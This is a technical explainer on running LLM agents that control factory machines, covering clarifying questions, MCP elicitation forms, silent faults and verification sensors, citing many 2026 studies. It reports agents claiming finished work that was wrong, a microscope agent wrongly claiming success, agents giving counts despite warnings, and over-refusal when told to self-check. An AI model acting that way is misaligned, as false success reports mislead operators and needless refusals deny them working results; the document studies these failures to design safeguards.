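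The table uses the same cost for both misreadings, but their costs often differ. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the operator meant "to 5" and a 40 percent chance of "by 5". Mistakenly setting the speed to 5 ruins the €60 part, for an expected loss of €24 (40 percent of €60). Mistakenly lowering it by 5 wastes only €4 of time, for an expected loss of €2.40 (60 percent of €4). If nobody is there to answer, the agent should lower the speed by 5, even though that reading is less likely. If the operator is there, a €1 question is still worth asking because it avoids the €2.40 expected loss.

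Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a general version of the rule that covers any number of readings and answers:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y)·V(y) − V₀

V₀ is the expected result of the best action the agent could take now. V(y) is the expected result of the best action after answer y, and p(y) is the probability of that answer. The value of information is the average of V(y), weighted by p(y), minus V₀. The agent asks question q only if this value is greater than c. If every answer leads to the same action, the value is zero. For example, the agent gains nothing by asking "Which machine should I clean?" when only one machine has a nozzle to clean.

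The rule's weak point is p, which usually comes from the model. If the model estimates a 1 percent chance of error when the true chance is 10 percent, it will act in the case in the table's second row, where it should ask. Dong and colleagues found that their models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate in a game of guessing animals but less accurate in medical diagnosis. An engineer can estimate L and c for each tool in advance, using information the model lacks, such as the value of the part in the clamp.

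People seem to follow a rough version of the same rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people imagined orders such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and had them rate how likely they were to act or ask, on a scale up to 100. When there were two cabinets instead of one, the rating for asking rose by about 20 points. A third cabinet made no clear difference to that rating, but it made people less willing to act without asking. When a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door, the rating for asking rose by only about 4 points. Operators may therefore expect the agent to ask whenever an order has two readings, even if a mistake would do little harm.

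### Why asking too often also fails

Confirming every instruction may prevent few more mistakes than confirming only the unclear ones. Suppose an operator gives 100 instructions in a shift. Five are unclear, and each has a 10 percent chance of causing a €60 mistake. The other 95 each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing the same mistake. Confirming the five unclear instructions would prevent at most €30 in expected losses, while confirming the other 95 would prevent at most another €5.70.

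| Policy | Loss from misread instructions | Cost of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | €35.70 | €0 |
| Ask about the five unclear instructions | €5.70 | €5 |
| Ask about all 100, and the operator reads every question | €0 | €100 |
| Ask about all 100, and the operator reads one in five | €28.56 | Up to €100 |

The last row shows confirmation fatigue, in which the operator has learned that "yes" is nearly always right and confirms most questions without reading them. The factory then pays for 100 questions and still loses five times as much to mistakes as it would with five well-chosen ones. When the operator confirms a mistake without reading the question, there is also a record that they approved it.

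These reading rates are invented, and the research on clarification gives little help in choosing better ones. Dong and colleagues warn that an agent that asks too often may lose people's trust, but they give each question a fixed penalty and didn't measure any operators. A fixed penalty leaves out confirmation fatigue, in which each additional question also makes the earlier and later ones less useful. A factory could measure this itself by occasionally recording how long operators take to answer, since an operator who confirms after half a second probably didn't read the question.

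### Calibrated sets of possible actions

Robotics researchers had a method for deciding when to ask before most of today's agents existed. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, called theirs KnowNo. It corrects for a model's unreliable confidence by comparing it with known answers:

1. The researchers collect examples, typically 400, and label the right action in each.
2. For each example, the model proposes four actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "not listed here". The model gives each option a probability.
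3. The software records a score for each example: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action.
4. It sorts the scores and takes a cut-off from the list. For a target of 85 percent, this is about the 341st smallest of the 400.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus the cut-off. If one option remains, it acts. If several remain, a person chooses.

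If the cut-off were 0.8, for example, the robot would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.2. For "drop speed 5", the model might give 0.70 to "by 5" and 0.25 to "to 5". Both would remain, so the robot would ask. For "drop speed by 5", the probabilities might be 0.97 and 0.02, so only "by 5" would remain and the robot would act.

If new situations resemble the calibration examples and people answer correctly, the method is proven to include the right option in its set at least as often as the target requires. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the agent then needs help more often. In a kitchen task with a target of 85 percent, the agent needed help 67 percent of the time with Google's PaLM 2 and 86 percent with GPT-3.5.

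A real robot arm using KnowNo sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. It completed 74 percent of 50 trials, just below the target of 75 percent, compared with 38 percent without help. The robot needed help in 58 percent of its steps and in 92 percent of trials, so the improvement took a lot of human attention. A simpler method that added up the model's raw probabilities succeeded about as often but needed help in 72 percent of steps.

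The guarantee covers only the choice of action and assumes that the robot can carry it out. It also counts all mistakes equally, so a factory could set a stricter target for the drill than for the conveyor. A new product or a new group of operators would need new examples, though labelling 400 of them took the researchers only one and a half to four hours.

### Estimating what an answer is worth

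More recent methods have the model estimate the value of each question directly. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash list possible intentions, give each a probability, simulate the answers to several questions, and ask the best question only if its expected benefit outweighed the burden of asking. They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives by hand for each condition.

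The two exceptions came at the highest penalties per question that the researchers tried with Gemini. At the very highest, an agent that never asked did better than the method. The method can still ask too much when questions are heavily penalized.

Dong's rule assumes that the task ends once the agent acts, but an operator can often correct a wrong action. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a system that accounts for this by comparing the value of asking first with the value of acting now and perhaps being corrected. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked. When simulated users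 could correct an answer with little effort, the system often calculated no benefit from asking first.

An agent has more reason to act on a slightly unclear speed change when the motor is running empty than on an unclear drilling instruction, because the operator can see and correct the speed but can't undo a hole. In the building task, human builders often acted first and then asked "like that?", which none of the tested models did. An agent could do something similar by moving the drill into position, stopping above the part and asking the operator to look before it drills.

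### Training a model to ask

Another approach is to train a small model solely to ask clarifying questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded such a model when the answer to its question made the user's true goal more probable. In simulated customer service with five different agents, the trained model on average raised the success rate by 3.7 percent and added only 0.3 steps per task.

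Asking more often did not help in one set of tests. An agent completed 15.4 percent of tasks without help, 14.9 percent with an untrained version of the model that stepped in 4.2 times per task, and 17.8 percent with the trained model, which stepped in 1.3 times per task.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to this kind of reward because it counts all information about the user's goal, whether or not it affects the outcome. For example, an operator's answer about which of two identical clamps to use would reduce the agent's uncertainty without changing the part. The objection is sound in principle, but neither group tested its method on the other's tasks. All of these systems also used simulated users, which don't tire of answering questions as real operators might.

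### Do current agents ask when they should?

Without such methods, agents are unreliable at judging when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of office and business tasks. In each pair, one task was clear and the other was almost identical but had one problem, such as a missing value, that meant the agent should ask or refuse. A pair counted only if the agent got both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always asks would score zero.

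The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of pairs right. These are the results for the three kinds of problem that most resemble unclear instructions on a shop floor:

| Model | Missing value | Ambiguous action | Conflicting requirements | All eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 33.3% | 63.5% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 33.3% | 40.6% | 52.5% |
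| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 53.3% | 25.1% | 47.8% |

Each kind had only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model tried them once, so small differences mean little. Models released since the summer of 2026 may do better, but more capable models aren't necessarily more careful. Across the 17 models, how well a model completed the clear tasks barely predicted whether it would stop at the unclear ones.

The agents also did not stop more often when the stakes were higher. In pairs where the agent managed the clear task, it correctly stopped at the unclear one 57 percent of the time when the task would change something and 59 percent when it only required a report. By the rule for asking, the first figure should be clearly higher. More thinking may not fix this, because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased.

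Some agents noticed the problem, but too late. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The factory equivalent would be unclamping a part and then asking which station it should go to.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the timing of clarification affects agents' success. They removed information from software and office tasks and supplied it at different points in more than 6,000 runs. On one group of tasks with an unclear goal, agents that received the goal after a tenth of the work succeeded at least once in three attempts 78 percent of the time. The success rate fell to 50 percent when they received it after 30 percent of the work. After 70 percent of the work, it was about 40 percent, no better than if they never received the goal. Information about where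 to find the data stayed useful until about halfway through the work.

When the models could choose whether to ask for clarification, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 50 percent of the way through. On a production machine, a question that late could come after a cut that can't be reversed, so the harness should have the agent settle the part, the operation and the quantity before the first movement.

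### How an MCP server asks the operator

An agent can ask in ordinary text, but the MCP server can also put a question to the operator itself. The protocol calls this elicitation. Suppose the model has read "drop speed 5" as "to 5" and calls the writing tool. The server's programmer has added a rule that any cut of more than half needs a confirmation, so the server leaves the motor alone and replies:

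```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 21,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "speed_choice": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Motor 2 is running at 100 rpm. Which speed do you want?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "speed": {
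                "type": "string",
                "oneOf": [
                  { "const": "95", "title": "95 rpm (5 lower)" },
                  { "const": "5", "title": "5 rpm" }
                ]
              }
            },
            "required": ["speed"]
          }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The client shows the operator a form with the two speeds. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) also allows a form to contain a number field with a minimum and maximum, a yes-or-no field or a free-text field.

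The operator can accept, decline or cancel. Declining is an explicit no, while cancelling may only mean that somebody closed the window. A server that controls a machine should not move it in either case. Forms can have default values, which the client should fill in beforehand. A default is convenient for a name, but leaving it out for a speed forces the operator to choose a value, rather than approve the model's guess by pressing "OK" without reading.

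The server receives a request to write 5, not the words "drop speed 5", so it can't detect that "drop" could mean either "lower to" or "lower by". It can catch a missing value, a conflict with the machine's state or an unusually large change. But if the operator had wanted the speed set to 5 and the model had instead lowered it by 5, from 100 to 95, this server would not have flagged the error. The model therefore still has to ask about unclear wording itself.

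*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) explains that until July 2026 a server could send a question in the middle of a call, which stayed open until the answer arrived. Now the server ends the call by returning the question, and the client makes a new call that includes the answer. This is cleaner for a machine, provided the tool sends all its questions before it moves anything. If it clamps the part, sends a question about the diameter and then starts again from the beginning, it will try to clamp the part twice.

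The server can give the client a token, `requestState`, to return with the answer. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* recommends that the token expire after a short time and apply only to the original request. These limits don't guarantee that an answer is used only once, so a command that is unsafe to repeat still needs a job number. The server should also read the machine's state again when the answer arrives. If the operator takes ten minutes to choose 95 and a colleague slows the motor to 60 in that time, "5 lower" no longer means 95.

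## What happens when the machine reports success but the work was not done?

A drill bit can snap without the controller detecting it. The spindle keeps turning, the PLC's program runs to its last step, and the tool call returns "Drilling finished." The agent then sends a part with no hole in it to assembly. A timeout would have given the agent a reason to look for a problem, but after a silent fault the agent has to check without being prompted.

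### What a success reply confirms

A reply can come from several points between the MCP server and the workpiece, and it covers only the steps up to that point.

| Source of the reply | What it confirms | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The MCP server | The server sent the command | The PLC may not have received it |
| A write to a PLC variable | The variable holds the new value | The PLC's program may ignore the value |
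| The start of a skill | The PLC accepted the job | The job may stop halfway |
| The end of a skill | The PLC's program reached its last step | The drill bit may be broken |
| A sensor on the workpiece | The hole is there, as far as the sensor can tell | The sensor may be dirty or badly adjusted |

When the wire-coating machine in Erlangen answered its operator, the model had only the second kind of confirmation.

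Many motors move by a counted number of steps, with no sensor to measure how far they travel. The controller records only the steps it commanded, so if a motor jams during a 2,000-step move, the record still shows 2,000 steps.

Silent faults are also harder to trace than explicit errors. An error message usually arrives with the call that failed, but the first sign of a silent fault may come several calls later, and the agent then has to work out which call went wrong. If an inspection finds an empty plate, the assembly module may have placed nothing, the wrong plate may have arrived, or the inspection camera may be faulty. The earlier replies mislead the agent because they all report success.

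### A simulated factory with hidden faults

The most detailed test of silent faults in manufacturing is the October 2026 study by Köhle and colleagues, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich. They simulated a small demonstration line with six modules around a hexagonal conveyor belt: a plate dispenser, two assembly modules, an inspection module, a recycling module and a delivery module. A typical order is a plate with five wooden blocks. If a product fails inspection, the recycling module removes the blocks and assembly starts again.

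The researchers compared three ways of arranging the agents, all of which ran on Gemma 4 31B:

- **Orchestrator:** one agent runs the belt and gives instructions to six other agents, one for each module. Each module's agent does its work and replies in plain text.
- **Peer-to-peer:** the six module agents work without a coordinator. Each can move plates on the part of the belt next to its module, and sends a message to the next agent when it passes a plate on.
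- **Single agent:** one agent has the tools of every module and the belt.

Each of the three arrangements attempted nine challenges ten times, for 270 runs. The first five challenges were orders without a hidden fault, although one involved refilling an empty magazine and another rebuilding a product after a failed inspection. Every arrangement solved all five in every run. In the sixth challenge, two orders ran at once, and the orchestrator failed one of its ten runs while the other arrangements failed none.

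The last three challenges each contained a fault that produced no error message:

- **Defective blocks:** every block in the first assembly module is bad. The module inserts them correctly, but the product fails each inspection. The second assembly module has good blocks of the same types.
- **An assembly module that places nothing:** `Insert` reports success, but the plate stays empty.
- **A belt that does not move the plate:** on one section, `MovePlate` reports success in the clockwise direction, but the plate stays where it was. The route in the other direction works.

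This table gives the solve rates, with the number of tool calls in the solved runs in brackets:

| Challenge | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective blocks | 20% (258–292) | 90% (35–92) | 100% (23–77) |
| Assembly module places nothing | 70% (44–230) | 100% (25–59) | 100% (26–52) |
| Belt does not move the plate | 100% (26–71) | 50% (35–62) | 40% (59–88) |
| Average of all nine challenges | 87% | 93% | 93% |

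An agent that knew about the fault in advance would need 18 calls for each of the first two challenges and 21 for the third.

None of the agents had instructions for dealing with these faults, so the solved runs show that a fairly small open model can work around a problem nobody described to it. The factory made this easier because it always had a second assembly module or a second route available. The study did not test a factory with only one assembly module, where the right response would have been to stop and report the problem.

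### Why no arrangement was best throughout

The two 93 percent averages include six challenges without a hidden fault, which almost every run solved. On the three fault challenges alone, the orchestrator averaged 63 percent and the other two arrangements averaged 80 percent each. The main result, which these averages don't show, is that performance depended on the type of fault. The orchestrator solved the belt fault every time but did badly with the defective blocks, while the other two handled the blocks well and did badly with the belt.

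The orchestrator solved the belt fault every time because it ran the belt itself. Its own conversation contained the command, the success reply and the plate's unchanged position, and its job was mostly limited to routing and coordination. It could therefore conclude fairly quickly that the clockwise route was unreliable and send the plate counterclockwise.

The orchestrator's view was less useful with the defective blocks, because other agents handled assembly and inspection. In the eight failed runs, it kept sending the plate back and forth between them without trying the second assembly module. Such runs lasted about 17 minutes on average before timing out, according to Köhle and colleagues. The orchestrator's instructions listed which module handles which type of block. That may have made it less likely to switch modules, but the study did not test other instructions.

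The single agent had the results of every assembly and inspection in one conversation. It switched modules in all ten runs, and in one of them its reasoning included "Wait, maybe I should try the other assembly module". But the single conversation became a disadvantage when the belt failed. The agent had to handle routing, assembly, inspection, recycling and delivery while its information about the plate's position conflicted with the tool's replies. It used more than a million tokens (units of text a model processes) on this challenge, almost six times as many as the orchestrator did.

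The peer-to-peer agents coped well with a fault inside one module, but a blocked belt affects several modules. One agent has to recognise the fault and explain it to others, and no agent is responsible for planning a new route. Köhle and colleagues acknowledge that the layout also put these agents at a disadvantage, because every plate has to travel on one central belt.

A factory should therefore choose an arrangement based on the faults it expects, and make sure each agent receives the evidence it needs for its decisions. An orchestrator might handle defective blocks better if it received the full inspection history of each assembly module. Each challenge was run only ten times, so small differences, such as 50 versus 40 percent, mean little.

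### How a retry loop builds up

The belt fault shows how an agent can get stuck:

1. The agent calls `MovePlate` and receives a success reply.
2. The latest summary of the factory still has the plate in its old position.
3. The agent treats this as a temporary problem and calls `MovePlate` again.
4. Another success reply arrives, and the plate is still in its old position.

Each repeated command adds another report of success to the conversation, which probably makes the model rate a broken belt as less likely when it should rate it as more likely. Nothing in the replies ends the loop, so the agent keeps repeating the command until it changes its explanation or reaches a limit.

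At cloud prices, even the worst loop in the simulation would have cost only about 26 cents. On a real line, such a loop would waste material and machine time. In an earlier challenge, rebuilding a product after one failed inspection added 21 calls, so the 258 calls in one of the orchestrator's solved runs could have built and dismantled the product about a dozen times.

A limit on repeated machine commands should count those whose expected effect has not appeared, rather than only identical calls. After two such commands, the harness could require the agent to try another route or stop. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured repetition after a tool had returned a wrong value. Agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 22.2 percent of runs, but with identical arguments in only 0.8 percent. Software that blocks only identical calls would miss nearly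 all of this repetition.

### What the current factory state changed

To measure the benefit of summarising the factory's state before each step, Köhle and colleagues ran the single agent without the summary. Its overall solve rate fell from 93 percent to 88 percent. The rate fell from 40 percent to 20 percent for the belt fault, and from 100 percent to 90 percent for each of the other two faults. These are differences of one or two runs per challenge, but the rate was lower without the summary for all three faults.

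Without the summary, the agent has to use its own past calls to work out where each plate is. If a plate is missing, the agent can't tell whether the belt has failed or whether it has lost track of the plate. The researchers did not repeat the comparison for the other two arrangements, because each agent in those arrangements sees only part of the factory and can't reconstruct the rest.

The summary could expose the belt fault because it did not depend on the reply from `MovePlate`. The simulation publishes an event when its state changes, so a plate that stays still produces no event. A simulation always has the true position of every plate, but a real factory would need something like a light barrier or a tag reader at each section of belt to detect it. If the summary's software updated the position whenever `MovePlate` reported success, the agent would receive the same false information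 twice.

The single agent failed to solve the belt fault in six of ten runs, even with an accurate summary. A correct reading gives an agent evidence of a fault, but the agent still has to interpret that evidence correctly.

### A microscope that barely moved

The same difficulty appeared on a real instrument at Boston College. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) let agents operate a microscope that scans a surface with an extremely fine metal tip. The agents had to reshape a damaged tip until the images showed the regular pattern of atoms in a crystal. The main models were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

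After each command that changed something, the harness automatically took the measurements that the researchers had linked to that command, such as a new image, and gave them to the agent along with the command's result. In one successful run, these images contradicted the agent's expectations twice. The first time, the agent pulled the tip back from a bump in the surface, and the second time it moved further away to find a clean area. It finished in 71 minutes, and a human expert confirmed the final image.

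Later, the motor that moves the tip to a new area jammed, and at first nobody told the agent. It noticed that something was wrong, guessed that the motor had carried the tip off the crystal and onto the surrounding glue, and ordered longer moves. Eventually it realised that it could not infer how far the motor had moved from the number of steps it had commanded, but it never identified the jam.

The operator then told the agent about the jam and raised the motor's drive voltage from 170 to 180 volts, a change the agent did not have permission to make. The agent sent three more commands of 2,000 steps each. The researchers compared images from before and after these 6,000 steps and found the same impurities in both, shifted by only about 6.5 nanometres. That is roughly a thousandth of a nanometre per step, far less than the width of an atom. The agent still completed the task, and the final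 image passed the expert's check.

Read-back is most useful when it measures the quantity the command was supposed to change. The images were an independent measurement and contained the evidence of the jam, but the agent received them as pictures of a surface rather than as a measurement of distance. If the harness had compared the images and returned "2,000 steps commanded, 2 nanometres moved", the agent could probably have diagnosed the jam much more easily.

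A model may also fail to use information about a fault. In two other runs, the prompt disclosed the jam from the start. Claude Opus 5 switched to short moves of 200 to 500 steps, checked the result of each one and completed the task in 116 minutes. GPT-5.4 mini, a weaker model included for comparison, received the same prompt but ordered moves of up to 3,000 steps and did not complete the task.

Some faults may be impossible to identify from the available readings. In another test, the researchers bent a tip on purpose without telling the agent. The agent first reported that the image showed the atomic pattern, but the operator rejected this claim. It later found unexplained spikes in the current and suggested that the tip had a second point, but never that it was bent. A human expert who took over couldn't get a satisfactory image either. Looking at the tip under an ordinary microscope before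 installing it would have revealed the bend.

### Cameras on a 3D printer

Similarly, a plastic 3D printer can report its temperature, speed and position, but it normally cannot detect whether the plastic has stuck to the layer below. In *LLM-3D Print*, Jadhav, Pak and Barati Farimani (2024) added two cameras, one above the print and one in front. After each layer, the printer paused and moved its nozzle out of the way. GPT-4o compared the new photos with those of the previous layer and listed any defects. Other agents then read the printer's settings, planned a correction and applied it before the next layer.

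The researchers changed the nozzle's height by hand before layer 9 of a wrench to test whether the system could detect a fault that was not in the printer's records. If they had used a command, the model could have found the change in the log. At layer 9, GPT-4o identified uneven plastic flow, loose strings of plastic and separation between layers, but missed a blob. The agents adjusted the height, raised the flow from 105 to 110 percent and pulled the filament back faster between moves to reduce the strings. At layer 10, the model detected that the height was wrong, and the agents kept trying to correct it.

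The researchers compared GPT-4o's findings with the judgements of 14 engineers and with expert labels, and they report high accuracy for flow problems and strings. However, both the experts and GPT-4o reported those two defects on almost every layer of the wrench, so a system that always reported them would also have scored well. The rarer defects are a better test. Experts marked blobs on five layers, and GPT-4o reported them on two of those. It reported warping on at least 11 layers, but the experts agreed on only three. It sometimes reported layer separation before the experts marked it.

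The corrected prints were visibly better, while a comparison print got worse from layer to layer. Fabbaloo's *LLM Agents Step Into The 3D Printer Control Loop* (2026) reports that in later compression tests, a corrected square structure withstood about five times the load of its uncorrected counterpart. Three other shapes withstood between 1.3 and 2.5 times the load of theirs. Wevolver's *AI saves 3D prints in real time* gives the largest increase as 5.06 times.

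These increases show that the GPT-4o system can rescue a badly configured print, which is useful, but not that it prints better than a skilled operator. The printers had a 1 mm nozzle, which is unusually wide and makes standard settings less suitable. For the wrench, the researchers also began with 25 percent less plastic than normal. A well-configured printer would leave less to improve.

Checking every layer also meant pausing the print for analysis, which took 15 to 45 seconds each time. Plastic oozed from the nozzle during these pauses and caused some of the strings that the system then tried to remove. Jadhav and colleagues suggest checking several layers at once, which would save time, but a defect could grow for longer before the system detected it.

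### How often do agents notice a silent fault?

Kraishan measured whether models noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered from it. The study gave six models 24 software tasks, such as managing files, booking travel and controlling a simulated vehicle, and caused one fault in each faulty run. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed argument. In the fourth kind, the tool reported success but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number 20 to 60 percent off.

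Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of runs with an error message and 58.8 percent of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of cases when nothing was wrong, so the 58.8 percent may overstate how often they noticed the wrong value. The three kinds of error message produced almost identical rates, between 91.2 and 91.6 percent, although they called for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the presence of an error message than to the content of a result.

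The researcher used another language model to judge, from what an agent wrote, whether it had noticed the problem, so an agent that changed course without comment would count as not noticing. This could explain part of the 32-point gap, but probably not all of it.

Two obvious remedies did not help. The first was using models that reason at length before acting. Their fault detection rate was 9.3 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models from the same families, and they changed their next action more often but did not recover more often. The second was an instruction to check after every call whether the result was as expected. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model family given this instruction, detected 60.6 percent of wrong values without it and 59.6 percent with it.

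Kaynar and colleagues found a similar pattern in their work on invented results. When a tool returned incomplete or garbled data without an error, agents repeated the call at most once in 91 percent of runs and usually worked with what they had. Telling them never to invent values helped a little after explicit errors but not when the data was incomplete. Their monitor was also of limited use because it started only after an error, and it never acted in 224 of 324 runs with incomplete data.

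Measuring the finished work makes agents' claims of success more reliable. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that design parts in computer-aided design software. Agents that worked in a single pass produced 22 silent failures in 156 attempts, and only 64 percent of their claims to have finished were correct. When the software made them measure the part before claiming to have finished, there were 5 silent failures, and 96 percent of their claims were correct. The share of attempts in which they claimed success fell from 98 to 81 percent.

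*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) reports silent failures in 13.2 to 17.6 percent of runs without a separate verification step and none in runs with one. That result covers only the types of wrong output that the researchers had prepared, and they warn against reading it as a general guarantee.

### Why a warning is not enough

An agent may use a result even after receiving a warning that the result is wrong. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested this in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* by having agents count the records in a catalogue matching two or three conditions. A faulty catalogue might, for example, ignore one condition and return a plausible number that was too high.

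Their system, SilentGuard, detects this with extra queries and a rule that any working catalogue must obey. For two conditions A and B, the rule is:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a warehouse has 120 steel parts, of which 30 weigh more than 5 kg. A working catalogue returns 30 parts for a query for steel parts over 5 kg, 90 for the other steel parts, and 120 for all steel parts. If the catalogue ignores the weight, it returns 120 for all three queries. The first two counts should add up to the third, but they add up to 240, so at least one of the answers must be wrong, even though each looks reasonable by itself.

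The researchers then varied what happened after a failed check. These are the averages for seven open models when the catalogue was faulty:

| What the agent received | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The catalogue's number and nothing else | 74.0% |
| Permission to answer "cannot be determined", but no warning | 73.3% |
| A warning that the number had failed the check | 70.1% |
| The warning and the permission | 18.2% |
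| No number, because the harness withheld it | 1.7% |

The models took some notice of the warning. In an earlier version of the test, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, and 40 percent of the wrong answers mentioned it. They still gave a number, apparently because they were asked for one. When they were also allowed to say that the count could not be determined, they had another acceptable answer, but no reason to choose it without a warning. Even with both the warning and this option, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 0 to 59 percent depending on the model.

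When the harness withheld the number, no model answered wrongly more than 4 percent of the time. Some stronger models also needed this protection. Without it, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4 percent of faulty runs. A warning with permission reduced that rate to 2.3 percent, but two other versions of GPT-5.6 still had error rates of 35.9 and 45.1 percent. With SilentGuard, the rates for all three were below 2 percent.

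Telling these three models to run the check themselves also prevented most wrong answers, but it made them refuse far too often. When nothing was wrong, their accuracy fell from 92.1 to 20.4 percent, while with SilentGuard it was 98.1 percent.

SilentGuard rarely finds the right answer, however. In 95.8 percent of the faulty runs with the open models, the agent gave no count. The equivalent in a factory would be a part that stays in the clamp with its status marked as unknown, which is safe but still requires someone to inspect the part. Having the harness calculate a replacement value is risky. When Dip and colleagues tried this on six new types of fault, the harness produced 49 wrong counts and marked them as verified.

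The system also missed faults that affected all its queries in the same way. In one test, the catalogue matched related words as well as the exact word, so its counts were consistently too high but still added up. The check detected none of the 36 cases, and 32 of the answers were wrong. The extra queries went to the same faulty catalogue, so they repeated the error and could not expose it.

### Choosing a sensor that does not share the fault

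A machine can have the same weakness if the confirmation comes from the component that failed. These are the readings that a drilling machine might give after its bit has snapped:

| Reading | Result after the bit snaps |
|---|---|
| The PLC's "finished" flag | Success, because the program reached its end |
| The counter of finished holes | One more, because the PLC counts completed cycles |
| The spindle's position | Success, because the spindle travelled the full distance |
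| The motor's load during drilling | Unusually low, because the bit was not cutting |
| A probe that moves into the hole | No hole |

The first three readings agree, but together they are no better evidence of a hole than one alone, because none of them depends on whether metal was cut. The counter can still show whether a repeated command ran, but not whether it cut anything. To verify the hole, the harness needs a reading that would be different if the hole were missing.

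Suppose a machine reports that it drilled 1,000 parts, but 20 of them have no hole. Reading the "finished" flag a second time finds none of the 20. A probe that detects 95 percent of missing holes finds 19. If the probe also gives a false alarm for 1 percent of good holes, it stops about 10 good parts, so roughly a third of its alarms are false. That may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a second measurement, but not if it scraps the part automatically.

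The comparison should be done by ordinary code, in this order:

1. Before the command, the harness reads the relevant sensor and stores the expected result, such as a hole at least 20 mm deep.
2. It sends the command and waits until the work should be finished.
3. It reads the independent sensor again.
4. If the reading matches the expected result, the harness passes the success reply to the agent.
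5. If the reading does not match or is missing, the harness replaces the success reply.

The replacement might look like this:

```text
drill_hole: NOT VERIFIED.
The PLC reported "finished", but the probe found no hole.
The part is still clamped. Do not drill again or release it.
Call request_inspection.
```

This follows from the catalogue experiment. The agent does not receive an unqualified success to pass on, and it can take an acceptable next step without pretending the work is finished. The same check should also be done before any retry, as *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* recommends for software.

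The check should come before any step that would hide the fault or make it more expensive to fix. An empty plate is easy to fix at the assembly module but wastes time if it travels to inspection first. If a dedicated sensor would cost too much, a simple measurement may be enough. For example, a scale under the assembly module would show whether the plate had become heavier after `Insert`, but not whether the block was in the right place.

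Two sensors can also fail for the same reason. Two cameras under the same failed lamp may both miss a defect, and asking a second language model to examine the same blurred photo adds little. A probe and a camera are a better pair, because dirt on the lens does not affect the probe. Engineers can test the whole check by regularly running a part with a known defect through the machine. If the harness accepts that part, the check has failed without reporting an error.

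## How can the result be wrong when every tool worked?

An agent can measure seven of eight parts and then report on all eight. Every call in such a run succeeds and every reading is correct. The mistake is an orchestration error, which means that the agent chose, ordered or combined its calls wrongly. A probe can detect a missing hole, but it can't detect this mistake.

Orchestration errors are hard to isolate because a wrong answer might also come from a faulty tool. In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026), Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues from the University of Michigan and General Motors ruled this out by taking the output of an existing monitoring program as correct. They tested only whether agents could collect and use that output.

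### Questions about eight welds

Ultrasonic metal welding joins metal parts without melting them. A tool called a horn vibrates about 20,000 times a second and presses the parts against a fixed anvil. Battery manufacturers use the process to connect lithium-ion cells. Horns and anvils wear out, and dirt on the metal weakens the joints. Both problems are hard to see on the factory floor, so the monitoring program infers them from sensor readings.

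For each weld, the program records about a second of data from a microphone and three sensors that measure the horn's power, its displacement and acoustic emission. It reduces these signals to 624 numbers. One neural network then classifies the tool as new, worn or damaged, and another classifies the surface as clean, polished or contaminated.

The agents could reach this program only through ten tools. Three searched and read files, and `load_cycle` loaded one weld into memory. The other six, including `classify` and `per_sensor_summary`, returned information about the weld the agent had loaded last. None of these six took a weld number as an argument.

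The researchers asked six questions. The first five were about the same eight welds, and the sixth compared two welds:

| Question | Right answer | Correct attempts out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Which weld has the highest probability of a worn tool? | 12891 | 13 |
| Which is the first weld in the list whose tool is not new? | 12891 | 14 |
| Which weld has the largest displacement signal? | 12915 | 15 |
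| Which weld has the most confident surface classification? | 12798 | 13 |
| How many tool classifications have a confidence below 99%? | 0 | 18 |
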